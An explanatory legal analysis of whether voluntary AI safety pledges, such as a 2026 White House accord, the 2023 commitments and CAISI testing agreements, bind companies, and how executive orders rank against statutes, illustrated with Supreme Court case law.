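# The legal force of voluntary AI safety commitments and executive orders when they conflict with statute

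## What it means for a commitment to bind, and which law prevails

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer to test, secure or limit its systems when no law requires it to. Joe Biden's White House published a set of these promises in July 2023, and Donald Trump's obtained another in September 2026. Both presidents also issued executive orders on AI, which are written instructions to federal agencies, and federal officials have attached promises to export licences and signed technology deals with foreign governments. Officials tend to announce all of these in similar language, but their legal force varies widely. When one conflicts with a statute (a law passed by Congress or a state legislature), the result depends on the type of document and the legal power behind it.

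On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside audits of the companies' most advanced models. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal weight, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis in National Law Review, reaches the same conclusion, noting that the text contains no penalties or regulatory requirements and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

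Calling a commitment "morally binding" does not by itself give it legal force. Under the State Department's rules for classifying texts signed with foreign governments (eCFR, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, 2023), a document that the parties intend to have "political or moral weight", but not to be legally binding, is not an international agreement. Those rules do not govern a deal with American companies, but they suggest that a lawyer in Washington would take "moral" to mean not legally binding.

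### Four senses of "binding"

People who call a commitment binding may mean that a legal duty exists, that a particular person owes it, that somebody can enforce it, or that a breach leads to some remedy. One of these can be true without the others, and much of the confusion about AI commitments comes from proving one and assuming the rest.

A legal duty must come from a source of law, such as a statute, a regulation or a contract, not from public expectation alone. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 companies that had signed the Biden commitments whether they would keep them, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. A company that abandoned the commitments would have broken no duty created by the pledge itself. The pledges may still have had some effect. Google and Salesforce published updates on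 their progress, though it is hard to know what either would have done without the pledges.

An executive order can also impose a duty on government agencies without imposing one on AI companies. The order Trump signed in June 2026 on testing advanced models before their release is an example. It directed national security and civilian agencies to act but only encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

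A rule can bind an agency even if no private person can sue to enforce it. The State Department rules quoted above require every federal agency to comply with them, but they also provide that a departure from them "will not give rise to a cause of action", meaning a right to sue.

Some duties have no remedy. A 1962 executive order by John F. Kennedy still sets out how officials must prepare later executive orders, including a legal review by the Attorney General. In *Executive Orders* (2021), Kevin Richards, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service (which does research for Congress), found no stated consequence for skipping these steps and noted that presidents have issued significant orders without following them.

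Agreements negotiated by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, bind in all four senses. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks and negotiates agreements with private companies to reduce them. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to a former CFIUS staff member in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Like a voluntary AI commitment, a CFIUS agreement is a negotiated promise by a company to the government. It binds because Congress gave the committee power to demand it and to police it.

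### The order of priority

American law ranks its sources, and the ranking decides most conflicts between them. The instruments relevant here rank as follows, from highest to lowest.

1. The Constitution. Congress and the President have only the powers that it grants them, so neither can enlarge those powers by passing a statute or signing an order.
2. Federal statutes and treaties. Article VI of the Constitution, in the passage known as the Supremacy Clause, makes both of them "the supreme Law of the Land", but it covers only statutes made "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, and a statute that contradicts the Constitution therefore fails.
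3. Agency regulations. An agency makes rules with power that Congress has lent it, and it cannot use that power to undo what Congress enacted.
4. Executive orders. A president needs a basis in the Constitution or in a statute for an order to have legal effect, so an order cannot override the statute on which it rests, and agencies must usually follow a set public procedure before they change a regulation to suit an order.
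5. Contracts. A contract binds the parties who made it, and an official signing for the government cannot promise what a statute, regulation or order forbids that official to promise.
6. Bare pledges. A company that makes a promise without a contract has at most limited its own conduct, and it cannot release itself or anyone else from a legal duty that way.

The Supreme Court applied the upper part of this ranking in February 2026, in a case about tariffs. Trump had imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress had not included a power to tax in the power to regulate, which invalidated the tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs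 Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Part of the Court's reasoning relied on the Constitution, which ranks above statute. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the Act partly unconstitutional.

The case also shows that an unlawful order can have substantial effects before a court strikes it down. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided the case. A company that receives an order of doubtful legality can likewise obey it for months before learning that it never had a legal basis.

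The ranking of regulations above executive orders is less strict than the list suggests. In July 2018 Trump directly amended three provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations by executive order, changing how the government hires administrative law judges. The order could change regulations because Congress had by statute given the President himself the power to make rules for the civil service. *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) notes that presidents from Truman to Obama had amended the same rules in the same way.

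Courts rarely let a president prevail over a statute, but they have done so where the Constitution gives a power to the President alone and so bars Congress from acting. In those cases, the Constitution overrides the statute. The usual starting point is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court rejected Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The legal power behind a document is therefore a much better guide to its rank than its title.

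State law ranks below all valid federal law. When Congress legislates within its powers, conflicting state law must yield, according to Justia's *The Operation of the Supremacy Clause*. Lawyers call this pre-emption. A federal official's preference does not pre-empt state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute workers who had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms, although federal law already regulated the hiring of unauthorized workers. The Supremacy Clause favours federal laws, the Court wrote, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". The federal government supported Kansas, so the Court did not have to rule against an objecting administration, but that statement does not depend on which side the administration took.

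This matters for AI because several states have passed AI laws that Trump dislikes. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court and telling his advisers to recommend a federal statute that would displace them. The order did not repeal any state law. According to Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework*, a uniform national policy would need action by Congress, and developers remained subject to applicable state and local laws. An executive order can help pre-empt state law if it carries out a valid federal statute, and some agreements with foreign governments can also displace state law. A company's pledge cannot do so, and a developer that has promised the White House one kind of audit must still give a state whatever reports the state's statute requires.

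### Executive orders, executive agreements and deals with companies

A president may sign an executive order, an agreement with a foreign government and a deal with company executives in the same month. News reports often fail to distinguish them, and their names do not make the differences clear.

The President uses an executive order to direct the executive branch. Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2010) reproduces the description lawyers most often repeat, from a 1957 House committee, which says that such orders generally govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". Indirect effects can be large, since an agency may have statutory power to refuse a company a licence or change the terms on which the agency buys from it. But that power over the company comes from the statute, not the order. An order is also easy to undo, because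 the President who signed it or a successor can generally revoke it. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated.

Trump signed one such order on the same day as the Accord, telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their correspondence, policy papers and other "non-statutory documents", according to ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name As Trump Gets Tech Giants To Sign*. The limit to non-statutory documents follows from the priority of statutes over executive orders. Where Congress has written "artificial intelligence" into a statute, those words stay until Congress changes them.

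An executive agreement, as Congressional Research Service (2026) also uses the term, is a binding agreement between the United States and a foreign government that the President does not submit to the Senate as a treaty. If it rests on the President's own constitutional powers, without approval from Congress, lawyers call it a sole executive agreement. Under the State Department's rules, the parties must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organizations, and they must intend to be legally bound. A signed text between governments that lacks this intention is a non-binding instrument, whatever its title. The Technology Prosperity Deal, which Trump and the British prime minister Keir Starmer signed in September 2025, covers artificial intelligence and nuclear energy among other fields. White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) calls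 it a "landmark science and technology agreement", but the words "deal" and "agreement" do not show whether it binds either country.

The Accord cannot be an executive agreement, because its signatories apart from Trump are company executives, and it does not work as an executive order, because it contains no instruction to an agency. A deal with companies is a pledge unless something else gives it legal force, such as contract law or a licence that depends on it.

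Coverage of the June 2026 testing order can easily leave readers unsure whether developers must take part. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that developers' participation would be voluntary. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* says the order "gives the federal government access" to the most advanced models 30 days before their release, which sounds as if the government could demand them.

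On 3 December 2026 White House officials met the six companies and announced dates for carrying out the Accord. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and "will aim to" have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An automated summary, HeadTopics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants*, described these measures as "not merely voluntary but mandated", but the White House itself said the companies had "agreed" and "committed". The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but they do not create a legal duty to keep it.

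### The questions to ask, in order

A lawyer assessing a new AI commitment can work through the following questions in order, because an early answer often settles a later one.

1. What kind of document is it? A pledge, a contract, a licence condition and an executive order can all contain the same promise about testing a model, with different consequences if the company breaks it.
2. What power supports it? For anything the government has issued or demanded, somebody must be able to name the statute or the part of the Constitution that allows it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court gave no legal effect to a president's memorandum on carrying out a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither source supplied the power.
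3. Does a statute forbid the commitment, or forbid someone to perform it? The government may lack permission to make a bargain that the company is free to accept. Or the bargain may be lawful while a company that carries it out breaks another law, as competitors might if they agreed among themselves to hold back a product.
4. Can another law enforce it? A pledge that creates no duty of its own may still count as a statement to customers or investors, and there are laws against misleading both.
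5. Does a foreign government's signature change the answer? It may bring in international law, though an international obligation is not always one that an American court will apply.
6. Can anyone bring it to court? The person suing needs a legal right to do so and has to choose the correct court. One group of challengers in the tariff litigation was right about the statute and still lost the ruling it had won, because it had sued in a district court when only the Court of International Trade could hear the case.

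## Working out what was signed: pledge, contract or order

To classify a signed document, a lawyer reads the text before the press coverage, usually starting with the verbs. "Shall" and "will" normally express a duty or a promise, "should" advice, and "aims" or "intends" a plan that the signer may drop. Drafters use all of these words loosely, so the verbs allow only a first guess.

A contract also requires consideration, meaning that each side must give or promise something in return for what it gets. If a company promises to test its models and the government promises nothing in return, there is usually no contract, however firm the company's wording. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if a particular person reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result, but companies tend to address safety pledges to the public at large.

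Drafters who expect a document to be enforced usually specify what happens after a breach, such as damages, termination or a procedure for disputes. They often include a disclaimer if they don't expect enforcement. Most recent executive orders end with a paragraph stating that the order creates no right enforceable in court, and agencies commonly put a similar line in their memoranda of understanding with companies.

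Whether a commitment is binding also depends on who signed it. Under American law, a company's president or chief executive can normally commit the company to a deal, even against the board's private instructions, because outsiders may rely on the authority the job appears to carry. Outsiders dealing with the government have no such protection, because an official can commit the United States only within the powers the official actually holds.

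### The Accord, clause by clause

The Accord's text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it on Truth Social with a separate page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed as chief executives, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI as its president. It is less clear which company Elon Musk signed for. Some reports say he signed for the AI developer xAI, while Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes him as chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI. By December the White House was listing SpaceX among the companies. The difference hardly matters if the Accord is a pledge, but it could matter a great deal if it is a contract, because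 courts do not ordinarily hold a parent company to its subsidiary's promises.

The text opens with a statement of opinion, which no signatory can breach: "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In the clause introducing the safeguards, the signatories likewise "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless* that any government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show such statements to be false. Some news reports have nevertheless made the text sound mandatory. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes it at length but introduces the quotations by saying that the document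 "mandates" the layers and that companies "are required" to adopt them.

The table below lists the four layers as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It sets them beside the dates that the companies agreed with the White House on 3 December, taken from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

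| Layer | What the Accord describes | Date added on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensuring that it does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
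| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | An independent body that assesses whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the other layers and see that problems get fixed | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

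Even if the Accord's verbs were stronger, a court would have trouble enforcing its undefined terms. American courts enforce a contract only if its terms are definite enough to show whether someone has broken it and what the remedy should be. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, pointed out that the Accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposes no way to measure them, as Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reported. A company could therefore design its own controls, choose the standard for judging them and hire an auditor to confirm that they meet it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly complained that the companies could define safety on their own terms.

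The signatories use firmer wording for their meetings, saying they "will" meet regularly "to establish standards and best practices". Martin notes that "will" appears only here. They still promise only to talk, and they don't have to meet at fixed intervals or agree on a standard. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

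Near the end, the signatories write, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This implies that the steps are not already law. The signatories add that, whether or not anyone requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is the strongest wording in the document. Unlike the earlier statements using "believe" and "should", it describes what these six companies are doing rather than what companies in general ought to do. Zuckerberg publicly took it that way, posting that the lab leaders had "committed to implementing robust internal controls", according to The Western Journal. A customer or an investor could reasonably do the same, which may matter under the laws against deception.

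The Accord is not a contract with the government, because the government gives nothing in return. Trump signed it, but its clauses set out duties only for companies and offer no funding, licence or legal protection to those that comply. Nor does the text contain a promise not to regulate them, and its line on codification suggests the opposite. The writer Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, nonetheless described the deal on his Substack as an agreement by the companies "not to be regulated", as Nautilus reported. That may be a fair guess about the politics, since Trump has separately ruled out federal AI regulation, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports.

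The argument that the six companies made a contract with one another is somewhat better, since mutual promises can count as consideration. But a court would still have to find that Nvidia meant to give Meta a right to sue it over the membership of a board committee, and nothing in the text suggests that it did.

### Deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

The December dates make some of the promises easier to check, but other parts remain vague. As Stan observes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the "minimum internal standards" due in January appear to be whatever each company adopts. If the government gave nothing in exchange for the promise in September, adding a deadline in December does not change that.

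The way the dates were recorded also makes a contract harder to prove. The White House published them in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. That statement is the government's account of what the companies agreed to, and a text signed by the companies would be much stronger evidence.

A deadline in an executive order can create a duty for officials who work for the President. The order that Trump signed on 29 September to rename AI gives his science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times. The adviser has a duty to meet that deadline because the President can give him instructions and dismiss him for ignoring them. The President has no such authority over when an auditor starts at Nvidia. A date is legally significant for a company only if something depends on it, such as a payment or the validity of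 a licence.

Nothing released by early October gave the Super Intelligence Force, the government body associated with the Accord, a role in enforcing the pledge, El Cronista reported. Trump announced the group on 4 October in a post on Truth Social. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

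Its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, gives the group 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks and standards. One of the questions is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The Accord contains no such reporting duty. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by congressional authorization. The lack of authorization is also the main legal point. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can investigate companies because Congress gave it that power. Sitting on a presidential task force gives him no new power over the Accord, though what he learns there might well affect which cases the agency opens.

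### The White House commitments of 2023

The Accord follows a model that Biden's White House used twice in 2023. In July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments, and in September eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined them. The September fact sheet, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes the July commitments as voluntary steps that companies could take while the administration worked on regulation.

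The 2023 text was more detailed than the Accord, as Martin also notes. The companies committed to testing their models internally and externally before release, sharing information about risks, guarding the files that contain a trained model against theft, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. They limited several of these promises to future models more powerful than anything then on the market. They also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The 2023 text's "commit to" is stronger than the Accord's "believe each company should", so on wording alone the 2023 text looks more binding.

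The more detailed commitments have the same legal status as the less detailed ones. The companies that made commitments in 2023 called them voluntary, the government gave the companies nothing in exchange, and nobody attached a penalty. The extra detail made it easier for outsiders to check progress and to embarrass a company that had fallen behind, which may have been its main benefit.

A pledge also applies only to the companies that sign it, whereas a statute could apply to companies without their agreement. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the Accord, even though its first sentence refers to "every company". Crowell & Moring point out that the Accord purports to represent businesses "deploying" frontier models as well as those training them, a much larger group, and that it remains to be seen whether they will adopt it.

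### The CAISI testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. On the same day, Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute that was deliberately broader in scope.

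These look more like contracts than the Accord does, since both sides contribute. The developer provides access to a model, and government scientists test it and report their findings. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding and described them as a framework for access to major new models before and after their release. Some memoranda of understanding are enforceable contracts, but agencies more often use them to describe cooperation that neither side expects to take to court, and they usually let either side leave on written notice.

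NIST also has a more formal option, the cooperative research and development agreement. In 1986 Congress authorised federal laboratories to make these agreements with companies. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and expertise but may not pay the company, and the parties agree in advance who will own any inventions. These agreements have a clear statutory basis and can create legal duties, although they too normally include a way to end them. It is unclear whether the 2026 testing agreements take this form or follow the 2024 memoranda, so it is also unclear exactly how CAISI or a developer could end one.

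In practice, a developer that wanted to stop taking part could probably do so with little legal consequence. The government would struggle to prove a financial loss from tests it never ran, and a court would be reluctant to order a company to hand over an unreleased model under a cooperative research arrangement. Congress has not made a CAISI test a condition of releasing a model, and the June 2026 order on testing does not do so either. The order expressly rules out reading its voluntary scheme as authority for mandatory licensing, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports.

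Some duties would apply whatever the agreement's form. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. A CAISI scientist who leaked details of an unreleased model could therefore face prosecution even if the memorandum had no legal force.

### When a deal with the government is a contract

Federal courts require four things before they find a contract with the United States: both sides intended to contract, one made a clear offer that the other accepted, each gave consideration, and the official who made the deal had actual authority. For ordinary government purchases, the procurement regulations reserve that authority to contracting officers, who hold written appointments stating its limits. A senior official without such an appointment generally cannot buy even a software licence for the government.

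A president can sometimes make a contract personally. During the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln hired a spy, William Lloyd, for $200 a month. In *Totten v. United States* (1875), the Supreme Court had no doubt that Lincoln could do this as commander-in-chief, but it dismissed the claim for unpaid wages because a trial would have exposed a secret arrangement. Lincoln's power came from his constitutional role in a war, so the case does not show that a president can make any deal he likes with a technology company.

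The usual starting point on an agent's authority to bind the government is *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Farmers in Idaho applied for government insurance on a wheat crop, most of it reseeded on land already sown with winter wheat. The local committee handling applications told them that the whole crop qualified, and the government-owned insurer accepted the application. A drought then destroyed most of the crop. A published regulation excluded reseeded wheat, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the farmers could not recover for that wheat. The majority reasoned that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority, even if the agent did not know its limits.

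This rule is harsh, and the dissenters thought it unreasonable to expect farmers to read the Federal Register, the daily publication in which the regulation had appeared. The rule is easier to defend when it is applied to an AI company with a large legal department. If a Commerce Department official assures a developer that its testing agreement replaces a licence required by statute, the developer still needs the licence, even if the official was sincere and the developer relied on the assurance.

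*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) applied similar reasoning directly to a statute. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing benefits. They gave him a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier. He followed the advice and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court refused to order the government to pay. Under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, money may leave the Treasury only as a statute provides, so an employee's mistake could not authorise a payment that Congress had not allowed. The Court left open whether bad official advice might ever help someone who was not asking for public money, but litigants have rarely won on that basis.

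Congress protects the same principle through the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, unless another law allows it. Promises to cover future losses are a particular problem because nobody knows how large the losses will be. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of the herbicide Agent Orange argued that the government had implicitly agreed to reimburse them for the cost of settling veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court declined to find such a promise, partly because the Act would ordinarily have barred officials from making it. An AI developer that delayed a model at an official's request, expecting the government to cover its lost sales, would face the same difficulty.

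The government can still owe money under a contract after Congress changes the law. *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones. In return, regulators let the buyers count goodwill, an accounting item, towards the capital the law required them to hold. Congress sharply restricted the practice in 1989. Three institutions then fell short of their capital requirements, and regulators seized two of them. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages, although the justices in the majority did not all agree on why.

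In *Winstar*, the institutions had to obey the 1989 law despite the government's earlier promise, so the case does not show that such a promise can defeat a later statute, as is sometimes thought. They won compensation because regulators had the power to make the promise when they made it and had agreed, in substance, that the government would bear the cost of a change in the rules. In *Merrill* and *Richmond*, the officials never had the power to promise what they did.

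An AI company hoping for similar protection would need a contract, an official with authority to sign it, and a term putting the risk of new legislation on the government. The Accord has none of these. If Congress passed a law in 2027 requiring audits much stricter than those in the Accord, the six signatories would have to comply and would have no claim for the extra expense. They would also struggle to argue that the change was unexpected, because the Accord raises the possibility of legislation.

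### Common misreadings

The President's signature probably causes the most confusion. Trump signs bills, executive orders and letters, and the ceremonies look much the same in photographs. His signature turns a bill into law because Congress has already passed it. It gives force to an executive order if the Constitution or a statute gives him the power to act. He has no comparable power to give force to a page of promises by company executives, so his signature there shows little more than his approval.

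"Shall" is nearly as unreliable. The June 2026 order says "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, where "shall" is part of denying a duty. When the word does impose a duty, the reader still has to check who bears it. "The Secretary shall develop a test" instructs the Secretary but does not require a developer to take the test. Even in a statute, "shall" can leave officials with discretion. Colorado law provided that police "shall" use every reasonable means to enforce a restraining order, but in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) the Supreme Court found that officers kept their traditional discretion and that the woman the order protected had no constitutional entitlement to its enforcement.

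A "voluntary" agreement is one a company was free not to sign, but it can still bind the company once signed. Companies enter almost all of their contracts voluntarily and still have to perform them. A developer may be free to refuse a cooperative research agreement with CAISI, but if it signs one that gives the government rights in any joint invention, it must honor those rights.

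## Executive orders on AI testing: finding the statute behind the order

Officials follow an executive order because the President supervises and can dismiss them. A developer such as OpenAI is outside this chain of command, so an order usually reaches it through an agency. The President tells the agency to use a power that Congress has given it, and the agency uses that power on the company, for example by issuing a regulation or demanding a report. Much more rarely, the power comes from the Constitution.

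The President's control over officials also has limits. Congress directed the Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, to credit some mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury official found they were owed, but Kendall credited only part of it. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court made him credit the rest and held that the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out does not include a power to forbid officials to carry them out. The same rule would apply if a president told an agency to skip an AI test that a statute required.

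### Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court rejected the seizure by six votes to three in *Youngstown*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the order needed support from an act of Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property, but the government's lawyers admitted that Truman had not met their conditions. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct or question industry for national defence, and which Joe Biden later used for AI. The lawyers called its seizure procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

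Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The President then has all his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate, and a challenger will usually lose.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. Jackson expected the result to depend more on events than on abstract legal theory.
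3. The action is incompatible with what Congress wants, as its statutes state or imply. The President has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the same subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already chosen other ways to deal with strikes and obtain property. Presidents rarely win cases in that category. One did in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which concerned a statute on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, because the Constitution gives the President alone the power to recognise foreign states. The President seems to have no comparable exclusive power over the testing of commercial software. Truman could not seize steel mills in wartime even as commander-in-chief, so a president without statutory authority would probably struggle to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

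### When an order and a statute conflict

Presidents often try to influence companies through government purchasing. A 1949 procurement statute lets the President set policies for economical and efficient buying. In 1978 Jimmy Carter used it to make large government contractors follow wage and price guidelines that were voluntary for everyone else. Unions sued, pointing out that Congress had declined to authorise mandatory wage and price controls. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), reasoning in part that nobody has a right to a government contract.

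In 1995, President Bill Clinton ordered agencies not to do business with contractors that permanently replaced lawful strikers. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). The National Labor Relations Act, as the Supreme Court had long read it, allows employers to hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay, and Clinton could not use a broad power under the procurement statute to take away what the labour statute allowed. The court also rejected the government's argument that the procurement statute gave the President so much discretion that judges could not review the order. *Reich* remains one of the main precedents for challenging an order as ultra vires, meaning beyond the issuer's legal powers.

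A rule requiring companies to let the government test their AI models before selling them to federal agencies looks closer to Carter's order than to Clinton's, because no federal statute gives developers a protected right to sell untested models. The comparison would be weaker if the rule also covered models the government had no plans to buy.

Most orders contain a savings clause, wording such as "to the extent permitted by law" that limits agencies to what existing law allows. In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the D.C. Circuit relied on such a clause when it reversed a lower court's decision to block an order by George W. Bush. The order barred agencies from either requiring or forbidding project labor agreements, which set employment terms for a whole construction project, on federally funded work. Under the clause, an agency that could not lawfully apply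 this policy had to follow the law instead. The judges thought the mere possibility that some agency would get this wrong did not justify blocking the whole order.

Despite *Allbaugh*, an order with a savings clause can still be unlawful. In January 2017 Trump directed two cabinet officers to ensure, "to the extent consistent with law", that "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, received no federal grants. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), government lawyers argued that the quoted clause confined the order to a few grants whose terms already required cooperation. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that reading 2–1. It held that Congress had not authorised the officers to withhold the money, and that a general phrase about legality could not cancel a clear command to withhold it. The court did narrow the remedy, sending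 the case back for more evidence on whether an injunction should apply nationwide.

Together, the two cases suggest that a savings clause protects an order that agencies can mostly carry out lawfully, but not one whose main instruction is unlawful. The June 2026 order has such a clause, but the clause is probably of little importance there because officials can lawfully set up a voluntary programme. If Trump replaced the programme with a command to stop the release of any untested model, the same clause would do little to protect that command.

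The tariff case of February 2026, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, raised a different question, whether a statute that gave the President emergency powers included the one he claimed. The Court held that the power to "regulate" imports did not cover tariffs. It noted that Congress had left tariffs off its list of what a president may do to imports in an emergency, and that no earlier president had used the statute to impose them in almost fifty years. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that it delegated a power of great economic or political importance, and they refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

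For AI testing, the case means that the government must point to words in a statute that cover the specific thing it wants a company to do. It is not enough that the statute concerns national defence, and judges will be suspicious of a new use of an old power.

### Biden's order of 2023 and Trump's of 2026

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 followed the two-step route described above. Citing the DPA, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest AI models. The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the trained models and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set a different threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or a lower number for models trained mainly on biological data.

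The part of Biden's order that relied on the DPA required developers to report test results, but he did not use the Act to stop anyone from releasing a model that had done badly in a test or had never been tested. Later accounts sometimes call this a testing mandate, which suggests something broader. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, for example, refers to "testing and reporting requirements".

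Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys defence suppliers, proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. BIS had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court had ruled on whether the DPA supported it. The revocation ended the President's instruction to Commerce but did not change the DPA, so a later president could give the instruction again.

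Trump signed his own testing order on 2 June 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), he had pulled an earlier version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones. The signed order asks developers for up to 30 days of access to their models, down from up to 90 in the earlier version.

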